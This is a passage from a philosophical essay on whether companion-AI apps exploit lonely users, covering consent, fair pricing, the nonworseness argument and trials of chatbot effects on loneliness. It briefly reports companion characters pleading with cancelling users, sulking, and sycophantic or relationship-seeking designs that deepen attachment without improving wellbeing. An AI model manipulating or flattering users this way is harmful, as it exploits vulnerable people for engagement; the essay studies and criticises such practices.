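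A continuity plan would set out what happens if the company fails or is sold. The company could promise that any buyer must keep its privacy commitments and that users' conversations won't pass to a new owner without their consent. It could also set aside enough money to run the service for three months after a failure, and keep that money out of creditors' reach. At half a cent a reply, this would cost $15 for a subscriber who receives 1,000 replies a month. For Character.AI's estimated 250,000 to 320,000 subscribers, the total would be between $4 million and $5 million, compared with revenue of about $30 million a year. Doing the same for all 20 million users, most of whom pay nothing, would be unrealistic, but the company could at least give them time to export their characters.

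Finally, a user should be able to stop paying without losing the companion she has built. The company could store it for a year after she cancels, unless she asks for everything to be deleted. She could then leave for a few months, find out whether she misses the companion, and come back at the price new users pay.

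## The view that consent and benefit make the sale permissible

A defender of companion companies can accept that the price is high, the user is lonely and the company has power over her, and still deny that the company wrongs her. On this view, she wanted the app, she is better off with it, and nobody had to offer it to her. One argument for the view compares the sale with no sale. Another, which Ferguson has developed, relies on her consent.

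### The nonworseness argument

Wertheimer gave the nonworseness claim its name, although he rejected it. In a passage quoted in full by Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Wertheimer imagines a seller using the claim to answer a charge of unfairness. For the subscriber who pays 20 dollars a month, the argument goes like this:

1. The company may decline to offer her a companion.
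2. If it sells her one for 20 dollars a month, with her agreement, she is better off than if it had offered her nothing, and the sale harms nobody else.
3. A sale that she agrees to, that leaves her better off and that harms nobody else is morally at least as good as no sale.
4. An act that is at least as good as a permissible act is itself permissible.
5. So the company may sell her the companion for 20 dollars a month.

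This argument doesn't depend on the fair price. Even if that price is only 12 dollars, the subscriber gains by paying 20, because the app is worth 50 to her. The same reasoning would permit selling the 3-dollar voice message after bad news, since the woman who bought it was glad to have it. It would even permit building an app to make users rely on it, as long as the app as a whole leaves them better off, because the company is free to offer no app at all.

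The argument is appealing because most of us do nothing for lonely strangers, and nobody accuses us of exploiting them. Zwolinski, whom Faraci quotes, finds it puzzling that giving someone a little help could be worse than giving none. A company that sells AI companions has done more for a lonely subscriber than a company that sells spreadsheet software. If we condemn only the companion company, we seem to be telling businesses to avoid lonely people.

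Some deals that both sides consent to and benefit from seem wrong, yet it also seems that no such deal could be wrong. In a 2013 thesis, Ferguson calls this conflict the paradox of exploitation. A defender of the companies resolves it by denying that any such deal is wrong, while a critic has to explain how one could be.

The argument is stronger for newcomers than for attached users. A company is surely free to decline a new customer. But if it has encouraged someone to rely on a character for six months, it may owe her some notice before withdrawing it. In that case, it can't defend a $60 price by saying she would be even worse off if it withdrew the character without notice.

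### Giving up a claim to fair terms

In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson concedes more to the critics by assuming that unfair terms are wrong in one respect, so the subscriber has a claim to better ones. But people can often release others from their claims, as a lender does by forgiving a loan. Ferguson argues that if the subscriber's consent is valid, it releases the company from her claim to a fair price, and the unfairness no longer wrongs her.

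Whether the subscriber can give up this claim depends partly on what rights are. According to the will theory, having a right means controlling whether someone else must perform a duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the right-holder a "small-scale sovereign". If the subscriber has a right to a fair price in this sense, she can waive it.

According to the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, and some rights may do this best if nobody can waive them. Workers can't sign away their right to a minimum wage, for example. Ferguson replies that this reasoning would give people too many rights. The subscriber gains 38 dollars a month from a deal at the fair price of 12 dollars, 30 dollars from a deal at 20 dollars, and nothing from no deal. If her interests are strong enough to give her a right against the 20-dollar deal, they should also give her a right against being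 offered nothing, which is worse for her. But hardly anyone thinks companies have to offer her an app.

This reply is too quick. Having to provide a companion to everyone who might benefit from one would be very burdensome for companies, but having to charge their own customers fairly would be much less so. The same interest could therefore justify the lighter duty without justifying the heavier one.

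The subscriber may also be better off if she can't waive her claim. If she can, the company will make the waiver a condition of the sale. Otherwise, it has to choose between selling at 12 dollars a month and not selling. It would probably sell, because serving her costs 5 dollars and it would still make 7 dollars a month. Being able to accept an unfair price helps her only if the company would otherwise refuse to sell to her.

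Ferguson also argues from cases where we already accept that consent matters. People who buy cigarettes, lottery tickets or risky investments often end up worse off, but we usually think they gave up any complaint about this when they made an informed choice. If consent can remove the complaint of a buyer who loses, it should also be able to remove the complaint of one who gains. Lottery tickets are a better example than cigarettes, since many people think it is wrong to sell an addictive product even to well-informed smokers.

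Another argument compares unfair prices with gifts. Ferguson had an old smartwatch that would have sold for about 75 dollars online. He considered selling it to a neighbour for 20 dollars but in the end gave it away. If an owner may sell a watch for a fair price or give it away, it is hard to see why she couldn't validly agree to a price in between. Similarly, if the subscriber may give the company 8 dollars a month as a present, perhaps she may also pay it 8 dollars more than it ought to charge.

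One might object that a giver wants the other side to gain, whereas someone who accepts bad terms would rather have had better ones. Ferguson answers that this difference lies in the person's attitude to prices that nobody offered, which the other side often can't know. Two identical sales could then differ morally through luck. That is a fair point about most shops, but a companion company can safely assume that few users mean their payments as gifts, and some users will have told the character that they can't afford the subscription.

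A user could also agree to a deal without giving up her complaint about it. Suppose she tells the company that 60 dollars is a rip-off but she will pay because she can't bear to lose her companion. Her agreement means the company isn't stealing the money, but she has not forgiven the overcharge. Faraci makes this point against Powell and Zwolinski's claim that sweatshop workers waive any right to better pay. If I owe you 100 dollars and you accept 50 because you have no way to make me pay the rest, I still owe you 50.

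Ferguson could reply that if a debtor threatens to pay nothing unless you accept a smaller sum, your consent is invalid because the threat is to do something impermissible, whereas a company is allowed to refuse to sell. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the subscriber meant to release the company from any obligation.

Ferguson's view is most convincing when refusing is easy. In one of Ferguson's examples, a well-paid academic takes an underpaid side job to fund a photography hobby. The academic understands the terms and isn't under any pressure. A companion user seems to be in much the same position if she has plenty of friends and pays 20 dollars because she can't be bothered to switch to a rival that she knows charges 8. It would be odd for her to say later that the company had wronged her by charging that price.

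Ferguson's argument doesn't require the nonworseness claim, except in the reply to the interest theory, where Ferguson accepts that the two arguments overlap. Valid consent can cancel a complaint even when the buyer ends up worse off, as with the lottery ticket, and whether or not the seller was free to refuse the deal. Someone who refutes the nonworseness argument therefore still has to answer Ferguson's.

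But Ferguson claims only that consent cancels the wrong of unfair terms, and it may not cancel other wrongs. A critic who objects to domination, or who objects as Wood does to using someone's grief to make a sale, could accept Ferguson's whole argument about prices. Harm to third parties would also remain, for instance if a user's children went without something because she spent money on gifts for her companion.

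### Duties that begin with the deal

The most common reply to the nonworseness argument is that some duties apply only to people who choose to deal with each other. Nobody has to play chess with you, but anyone who does must not cheat. Similarly, a company needn't sell the subscriber a companion, but if it does, it must do so on fair terms. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) defends such a duty for factory owners, even though they were free not to hire anyone.

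Medical research ethics already contains such a rule. Malmqvist (2017) explains in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* that the sponsor of a clinical trial doesn't have to run it in a poor country, even if people there would benefit. A sponsor that does must not exploit the participants, even if they would consent and gain. Some critics find these norms deeply puzzling, for the same reason Zwolinski finds it puzzling to condemn a sweatshop.

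Zwolinski objects that conditional duties are unfair to the people who have them, because someone who deals with a person in need is already doing more than morality requires and shouldn't have to meet extra demands. Faraci agrees that some conditional duties would be bizarre, such as a rule that you needn't give to charity, but that if you give anything you must give 10% of your income. The reason to give is that it helps people, and that can't explain why giving a little should oblige you to give a lot.

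But unlike a donor, a company that sells an app produces a gain together with the subscriber, which raises the question of how to share it. Faraci argues that fairness matters separately from welfare, and becomes relevant only once there is something to share. The company's duty is to avoid keeping too much of the gain, not to help her more because it has already helped her a little.

This seems right, and it casts doubt on the step from "she is better off" to "the sale is at least as good as no sale", which holds only if nothing matters morally except welfare and consent. Faraci concludes that the nonworseness claim depends on a moral theory and can't serve as a neutral starting point that everyone must accept, but doesn't claim to have proved that fairness matters enough to make such sales wrong.

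Berkey (2020), in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, agrees about that but doubts that our duties can begin so late. Suppose an employer has one job to offer and two equally good applicants. The numbers in the table show how well off each person is, and anyone below 50 can't meet their basic needs.

| | Employer | Poor applicant | Comfortable applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
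| Before anyone gets the job | 500 | 40 | 200 |
| Comfortable applicant gets a fair wage | 512 | 40 | 210 |
| Poor applicant gets an unfair wage | 520 | 42 | 200 |
| Poor applicant gets a fair wage | 512 | 50 | 200 |

If fairness applies only within a deal, the employer may hire the comfortable applicant and ignore the poor one, but may not hire the poor applicant on terms that would help him slightly. Berkey finds this hard to reconcile with concern for the poor. Berkey concludes that an employer who is going to hire someone may have to choose the poor applicant and pay him fairly, not that low wages are acceptable.

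Companion companies could face a similar complaint if they avoided lonely customers because treating them well was expensive. But unlike an employer with one vacancy, they seldom have to choose between customers. Software can serve both lonely and sociable users, so a company can usually treat its lonely users fairly without turning anyone else away.

### Refusing to help, and helping badly

Another reply denies that the company was free to offer nothing. *The Exploitation Problem* (Horton 2019) tries to avoid concluding that we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them, without taking a very demanding view of what we owe them. Muñoz explains Horton's solution with the case of Bob, who needs 1,000 dollars for an operation to save his sight. You could give him the money in return for 100 days in your sweatshop, working 16 hours a day. His work would be worth far more than 1,000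 dollars to you, so you could instead offer him much easier work and break even. Horton thinks you must spare someone a serious harm if you can do so without loss to anyone, so you would be wrong to refuse Bob altogether as well as to exploit him.

On this view, exploiting Bob is no worse than ignoring him, because ignoring him is also wrong. If loneliness is a serious enough harm, a companion company that can serve one more user for 5 dollars would have to at least offer to do so at that price. That is a demanding rule for a business, which also has to recover the cost of building the app, yet people who would have to spend money to help would have no duty to do so. Muñoz's own objection is that breaking even isn't always possible, and that exploiting Bob would still seem wrong if your only options were to exploit him, give him the money or do nothing.

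Muñoz instead rejects the idea that an act must be permissible if it is at least as good as a permissible one. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both by holding open an escape route, but either way the building will crush your arms. You may refuse, because the injury is so severe. But if you accept the injury, it would be wrong to save only one child when you could just as easily save both, even though saving one is surely no worse than saving none.

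Muñoz explains this by appeal to a prerogative, roughly a moral permission to avoid making a sacrifice. It permits you to save nobody, but not to save only one child, because saving the second would require no further sacrifice. Similarly, the company's right not to deal with the subscriber needn't include a right to deal with her unfairly.

The comparison is imperfect, as Muñoz acknowledges. You lose nothing by saving the second child, but the company loses 8 dollars a month by charging the fair price. To explain why the company is not permitted to protect this income, we need an account of what makes exploitation wrong. Muñoz has therefore shown that a beneficial sale *could* be wrong, but has left it to theories of fairness, need or power to show that it is.

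Bailey has also doubted that an act is always permissible if it is better than a permissible one. According to Faraci, Bailey argues that people who think we must always produce the most good should reject the nonworseness claim, since an act can be better than doing nothing and still fall short of the best. That follows, but such people would also deny that the company may do nothing when it could do some good. Faraci notes that few contemporary consequentialists are that strict.

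### The fairer app

The nonworseness argument compares having the app with having no app. That comparison makes sense when a seller could not offer better terms, or would lose money by doing so. But a companion app company has already built its software. It could lower a price, drop a deadline or stop the character from pleading with people who try to cancel, and the app would usually still exist. The realistic alternative to an exploitative app is therefore often a fairer version of the same app.

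A better option can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Parfit (1996) discusses a woman who could have a child with a disability. This might be permissible if she had no other way to have that child, but if she could have the same child without the disability, it would plausibly be wrong to choose the disability. Similarly, the company can offer the subscriber nothing, sell to her at 20 dollars, or sell to her at 12 dollars and still make 7 dollars a month. It may be free to offer nothing, but it doesn't follow that it may charge 20 dollars when it could charge 12.

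Faraci describes a weaker nonworseness claim that Ferguson once proposed: if several deals would benefit both sides, at least one of them is morally better than no deal. This is easier to believe, but the better deal could be the one at 12 dollars. Faraci finds the weaker claim unsatisfying because it doesn't capture the thought that an unfair benefit is better than leaving someone in poverty. That thought is powerful when a sweatshop worker has nowhere else to go, but much less so when the alternative is the same app for 8 dollars less.

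Even if the company wouldn't offer the fairer app, as a defender could reply, its unwillingness can't make the current terms permissible. Otherwise, any seller could justify any terms by refusing to offer better ones.

A company has a better excuse if it can't afford to drop its emotional sales pitches, since margins can be thin. If its app would close without them, users can choose only between that app and none, and the nonworseness argument regains much of its force. But thin margins across a whole business don't show that it needs any one practice to survive. A company that says it needs to sell voice messages to users who are upset should be able to say how much it earns from those sales and why it couldn't raise the money in some other way.

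A defender could also point to the hundreds of rival apps. If one of them is fairer, a newcomer who knows about it and still picks the more expensive app has little reason to complain. This defence is weaker for attached users who can't move their companions. The fairer rival also makes the benefit of the more expensive app look smaller, since a newcomer without that app would probably use the rival rather than nothing.

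The possibility of a fairer app is relevant to whether a user has waived her claim. A user who turns down a fairer version has made a choice about fairness, but if the company never offered her one, she has only decided that the app is worth the money. This possibility doesn't refute Ferguson's argument, which doesn't involve comparing the sale with anything.

### Honest terms, competence and freedom to leave

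Even if the defence succeeds, companies still have to be honest about what they are selling, because a user can't agree to terms she doesn't know about. On Ferguson's account, when a company lies to get a high price, the lie is the main wrong. The price also wrongs the user, but only because the lie has made her consent invalid. Seewa AI's false promise of encrypted chats would violate this honesty requirement at any price. So would some of the unclear or false information that Rauh and colleagues found, at least where the truth would have changed a user's decision.

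The user must also be competent to decide and have time to think. Ferguson gives the example of a university that demands an instant answer to a job offer. Such pressure, whatever the reason for it, can invalidate consent if it makes people choose something they would have rejected after a little thought. A discount that expires in ten minutes is suspect for the same reason, especially if the app offers it late at night to someone who is upset.

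Finally, she must be free to leave. Her agreement to pay for March doesn't cover April, so a company that hides the cancel button is relying on consent that she may no longer give. But the defence doesn't clearly require the company to let her move her companion's memory to another service. A defender could say that she accepted the lock-in when she signed up, but only if the company had told her, before she became attached and in words she would notice, that she could never take her companion elsewhere.

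### The charge of paternalism

Defenders often add that their critics are paternalists, who want to override someone's choices for her own good. The subscriber has compared her evenings with and without the app. She knows her own life better than a philosopher does, and she would subscribe again. Ferguson's thesis notes that the paradox is especially hard for liberals, because they don't want to tell someone like her that she is wrong about what is good for her.

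The charge is serious against critics who say that her comfort isn't real or that she ought to want human friends instead. Such critics might be right about some users, but they need evidence about those users' lives, not just a general dislike of artificial companions. The charge is also serious against anyone who would close the app to protect her from a bad price, since she has said she would rather pay it than lose her companion.

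It fails against critics who only want the company to treat her better. Someone who says the company should charge 12 dollars instead of 20 wants to limit only the company's choices and isn't questioning her judgement, because she would also prefer to pay 12.

Critics can also think a sale is wrong without wanting anyone to stop it. Zwolinski's early defence of sweatshops, which Faraci quotes, distinguished the claim that sweatshops do evil from the claim that anyone should ban or boycott them. Faraci explains why the first claim does not imply the second. The factory owner can choose to pay a fair wage, but outsiders may be able only to leave the unfair deal in place or end it. If a campaign against a companion app would merely drive it out of business, its users might have good reason to oppose the campaign, even if they agree that the company overcharges them.

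## Do users gain, and compared with what?

Defending companion companies depends on the user gaining. If she loses, critics can simply object that the company harmed her, though they can object to unfair terms or to the company's power even if she gains. Whether she gains depends on what we compare her situation with, and at least four comparisons are reasonable.

Suppose the subscriber rated her life 5 out of 10 when she downloaded her app and rates it 6 a year later. The last three ratings in the table are guesses about how she would rate her life in other circumstances.

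| Baseline | Rating | Effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Her life before the app | 5 | gain of 1 |
| No app from tonight | 4 | gain of 2 |
| A similar app without the disputed practice | 7 | loss of 1 |
| The life she would have built otherwise | 8 | loss of 2 |

If the app closed tonight, she would miss it badly. A version whose character didn't sulk when she went out would have left her more evenings free for friends. If she had never found a companion app, she would have been bored enough by March to join a choir, where she would have made two close friends.

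Exploitation is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been with no deal. If the deal has lasted a year, the comparison is with a year without the app. By that comparison, the subscriber in this example has lost, even though she is happier than before and would hate to give the app up. But if she would otherwise have spent the year alone at 5, she has gained.

Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The comparison with a better app suits their purpose, which is to find design faults, but it doesn't show whether users lose by signing up. Someone who gains 1 point from an app that could have given her 2 is still better off than she would be without it. Any complaint she has would be about mutually advantageous exploitation.

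### What a conversation does for an evening

Talking to a companion often makes people feel better for a while. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports on experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who found that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week. In the longest experiment, people who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day were about 6 points less lonely afterwards on a 100-point scale. A comparison group that only answered daily questions also became less lonely over the week, so the experiment is good evidence that a conversation brings relief but only weak evidence that the relief builds up.

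In another experiment, the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but only texting a person reduced their loneliness.

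Most trials compare a chatbot with no chatbot or with a different one. This trial also compared it with human contact the students might have had instead, which is closer to the life a user might have had without the chatbot. But new students are surrounded by people who want to make friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

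*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature.

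### Trials that compare one design with another

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four.

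The finding about heavy use doesn't establish cause, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. People who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none, since everyone had one. Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Any comparison with a user's earlier life leaves room for such explanations.

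In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

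In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. Their users felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

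After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (an estimated 0.00 standard deviations) or to loneliness and social connection (0.04). A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and anything below 0.2 is usually considered small. People told to discuss emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

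This is strong evidence about one practice. Making the AI seek a relationship increased attachment without improving users' lives, compared with a similar product that didn't seek one. The effect was strongest for moderately warm models, and Kirk and colleagues calculate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and most hadn't looked for a companion. Someone who badly wants one might benefit more, or become more dependent.

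Flattery seems to have a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest, which lasted three weeks, people who talked to an AI that habitually agreed with them became less satisfied with their real social lives. When given a choice of response styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. So a company could give users what they prefer and still leave them worse off than a blunter version would.

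### A year of use

Long studies come closer to the subscriber's situation, but they have to observe how much people choose to use chatbots instead of assigning it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey, four months later. People who felt more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use didn't, however, predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

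Two studies looked at people who had chosen a companion app for themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing, a large gap. But they also tended to have fewer friends and relatives to turn to, and a single survey can't show whether the app use or the low wellbeing came first. Intensive use by itself was associated with higher wellbeing, so counting hours is a poor way to identify users who are worse off.

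The same team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, has since surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who engaged more deeply at the start tended to stay engaged, and those who stayed engaged had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with people in person. But this link was tiny. Someone whose initial engagement was one standard deviation above average would, through continued engagement, score only 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later.

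The explanation is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured wellbeing and current use. A user might have seen less of her friends because of the app, or used the app more because her friends had moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original users never answered the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

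Randomly assigning people to give up a product avoids some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 services in their browsers. The two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

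Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and everyday tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially. People who lost a companion AI they loved might react differently. But the trial shows that a product can make people a little lonelier without their noticing, and that researchers can detect this by taking the product away long enough for habits to change.

| Study | Participants and length | Researchers' institutions | Baseline |
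|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults, one week | Harvard Business School and others | no app that evening |
| Li and colleagues, reported by UBC | 296 students, two weeks | British Columbia, Pennsylvania | a journal, or contact with a stranger |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | MIT, OpenAI | similar chatbots |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Oxford, UK AI Security Institute, Mercor, Meedan | the same AI, less eager for a relationship |
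| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 adults in five studies, up to three weeks | Oxford, Stanford, UK AI Security Institute | similar AI without the flattery |
| Folk and Dunn | over 2,000 adults, one year | British Columbia | the user's own earlier loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 1,131 users, once | Stanford, Carnegie Mellon | other users only |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | 439 users, about a year | Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, Oxford | the user's own earlier wellbeing |
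| Zhao and colleagues | 625 users, two weeks | Stanford, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon | two weeks without AI |

OpenAI staff helped run a trial of the company's own product, though its finding about heavy users was unfavorable to the company. The more serious gap, in the last column, is that none of these studies compares how paying users of a companion app fare over a year with how they would have fared without it. Short-term relief is well supported, but neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm to the typical user is.

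### Why the average user may be the wrong one

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect could mislead us about exploitation. Suppose an app has 100 paying users. Ninety pay 5 dollars a month each and gain 2 points of wellbeing. The other ten pay 100 dollars a month each and lose 10 points. Users gain 0.8 points on average, so a trial would show a benefit. But the company earns 1,000 of its 1,450 dollars a month from the ten users the app makes worse off.

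No public evidence shows that any companion company's income looks like this, though low average spending, like MiniMax's, doesn't rule it out.

The trials provide little evidence about such people. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about 28 minutes a day. According to Minh Luong, the average OpenCharacter user spent roughly that long, and the heaviest users spent hours. More than 70% of the trial's participants had never used a companion chatbot.

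An average of zero can also hide people changing in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues looked at how each person's feelings changed over the month. About 45% came to like the AI more and miss it more when conversations ended, as people might with any good product. But 23% missed it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed emotional topics, as companion users do, it was about one additional person for every 11.

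Those signals cover four weeks and are not diagnoses, and some of these people would probably have lost interest by the summer. But for a product with millions of users, one in 11 would be a lot of people.

### Gaining in January and losing by December

The same person can also gain at first and lose later. Suppose that in her first month a user values the comfort of her AI companion at 50 dollars. She pays 20 dollars for the app and gives up only some television, so she is 30 dollars better off. By the twelfth month the novelty has faded and the comfort is worth 30 dollars to her. She has also stopped going to a weekly quiz, and two friends there no longer call. She would value that loss at 40 dollars a month. After paying the 20 dollars for the app, she is 30 dollars a month worse off than if she had never started.

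If the decline is steady, her gains and losses cancel out over the year, but a study that ended in March would have found a clear benefit.

She may still have good reason to renew in December. Her friends won't start calling again because she cancels, so next month could be worse without the app than with it. The company could truthfully say that every renewal benefits her compared with stopping, even though the renewals as a whole have harmed her. We therefore shouldn't judge a long relationship only one month at a time, even though that is how users are asked to renew it.

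The evidence makes parts of this story plausible. Kirk and colleagues found that enjoyment fades while attachment grows, and Zhang and colleagues found less time with people among those who stayed engaged. Nobody has yet followed the same users closely enough to show both changes together. In a happier version, a user gains confidence from her companion, joins the quiz and cancels her subscription. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, another of Dunn's studies found that people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it.

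### What a willingness to pay can prove

The subscriber in the running example would pay up to 50 dollars a month for her app. Economists often treat such a figure as the best measure of benefit, because she knows her own life and is the one who loses out if she is mistaken. It is much better evidence than an outsider's hunch that she ought to have human friends, but it can misstate her benefit in several ways.

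If a companion was worth $50 to a user when it was new, and she would pay $200 to keep it now that she is attached, part of the increase may be what she would pay to avoid grief. Avoiding that grief is a benefit compared with losing the app tonight, but not compared with never having had it.

The product may also have created the user's wish for more of it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people want AI companions more but didn't make them healthier or less lonely. If an app makes a user want it more and willing to pay more for it, her willingness to pay more doesn't show that the app has improved her life.

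Self-control is a further problem, because a user's behaviour alone doesn't tell us which of two conflicting wishes to respect. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Similarly, a user might decide every morning to be in bed by eleven and still be talking to her companion at one.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people limit their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. Someone who always uses an app as much as she planned wouldn't need a limit. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also paid people to cut down temporarily, and use stayed lower after the payments ended, which is a sign of habit. A companion company could run the same test by letting users set a limit each morning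 for that evening. If someone would pay to stop after 20 minutes, we shouldn't count her second hour as a benefit just because she used it.

Whether users gain from a product also depends on whether other people use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied how much money college students would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram, either alone or along with other students. By the usual measure, the students benefited from the platforms, but much of the payment they required reflected the harm of being left out. Once the researchers accounted for that, the benefit became a loss. Many users would have preferred the platforms not to exist.

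Few people feel left out because they lack an AI companion, so this trap is probably weaker. The spillover more likely falls on people the user no longer sees. Zhang and colleagues point out in their follow-up that when someone turns to a companion, her friends and family lose company and support too. Researchers could measure this by asking people what they would pay for a friend to use a companion less. Large amounts would cast doubt on the nonworseness argument, which assumes that the sale harms nobody else.

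Zhao and colleagues' trial shows that the payment people want for giving up a product can be a poor guide to how it affects their wellbeing. The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which over a month is more than eight times the price of a 20-dollar subscription. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely. They may still have been right to want payment, because AI saved them work and loneliness isn't all that matters.

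Payment is better evidence that a user benefits when she has recently lived without the product. Suppose she took two months off while the company preserved her companion, then came back at the price new users pay. She would know what life is like with and without the companion, and fear of losing it would have little influence on her choice.

### Whether a simulated friendship is a good

All these studies measure feelings, behaviour or people's opinions of their own lives. Some critics think these measures leave out what matters, because friendship is valuable in itself and an AI companion offers only the feelings that go with it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to *have* friends, not just feel as if they did.

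Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, who believes her friends are real, the subscriber knows that her companion is software. She is more like a person who cries at a novel, and people don't generally think novels are worthless because their characters don't exist. If she values the conversations for what they are, it is hard to see what she has got wrong.

A less familiar argument concerns what the user can give. On Aristotle's account, friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, which requires each to have a life that can go better or worse. If a companion character has no such life, the user can't be a friend to it, however kindly she treats it. Making the character warmer or more attentive to her wouldn't change this.

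Li's experiment offers weak evidence that this matters to people's wellbeing. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person. Li suggests that the chance to give support may be what AI companions lack. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and the students who texted a person may have become less lonely for a simpler reason, such as having met someone new.

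Many users feel they are giving their companions something. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who stopped talking to his companion for a day because he worried about what would become of her if he could no longer look after her. His concern is admirable if there is someone there to abandon, but otherwise he bore the worry and nobody gained from it. Some philosophers think AI systems may have interests. If they are right about companions, the argument that nobody can befriend one would fail, but the product would then raise a much bigger question than whether its users benefit.

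A defender of companion AI can accept that it isn't a friend and still argue that it's worth paying for, as a hot bath can be. The critics' argument shows that a user who thinks she has found a friend benefits less than she believes, but it doesn't by itself show that she has lost anything.

The dispute matters most when a companion app replaces a person. Suppose a user drifts away from an old friend and gets just as much comfort from her app. She has lost nothing if only feelings matter, but if friendship is good in itself, she has lost something important that a loneliness survey wouldn't detect. The second view seems more plausible, at least for a user who would be sorry to see what had happened. It gives researchers a reason to count users' friendships as well as ask how they feel.

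### What would show that a deal is harmful

The most useful trial would start before people became attached. A company launching a new companion could admit a random half of its adult applicants at once and put the rest on a waiting list for a year. Researchers could then compare the two groups' wellbeing, friendships and finances. People on the list might try other apps, which would make the companion's effect harder to measure, but the comparison would come close to showing how users' lives would have gone without it.

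If people on the waiting list were better off overall, the typical sale would be harmful, even if the early users enjoyed the app. If only the heaviest spenders were worse off than similar people on the list, the sales to them would be harmful, but the judgment of other sales wouldn't change. To find those similar people fairly, researchers would need to collect comparable information from both groups, for instance by asking everyone at the start how lonely they were and how they planned to use the app.

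Researchers could pay a random half of people who are already attached to their companions to stop using them for six months, while the company preserved the companions. Distress in the first few weeks would prove little, because people also grieve for things that were bad for them. If those who had stopped were seeing more of their friends by the sixth month and didn't want to go back, that would be better evidence that the companions had been bad for them.

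Some findings that critics often cite aren't enough to classify a case as harmful. Neither users' loneliness nor their distress at losing a companion shows that the app made their lives worse. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that less flattering or less clingy general-purpose AI would serve users better. Similar evidence about a companion app would show that the company could treat its users better, but they might still be better off with the app than without one.

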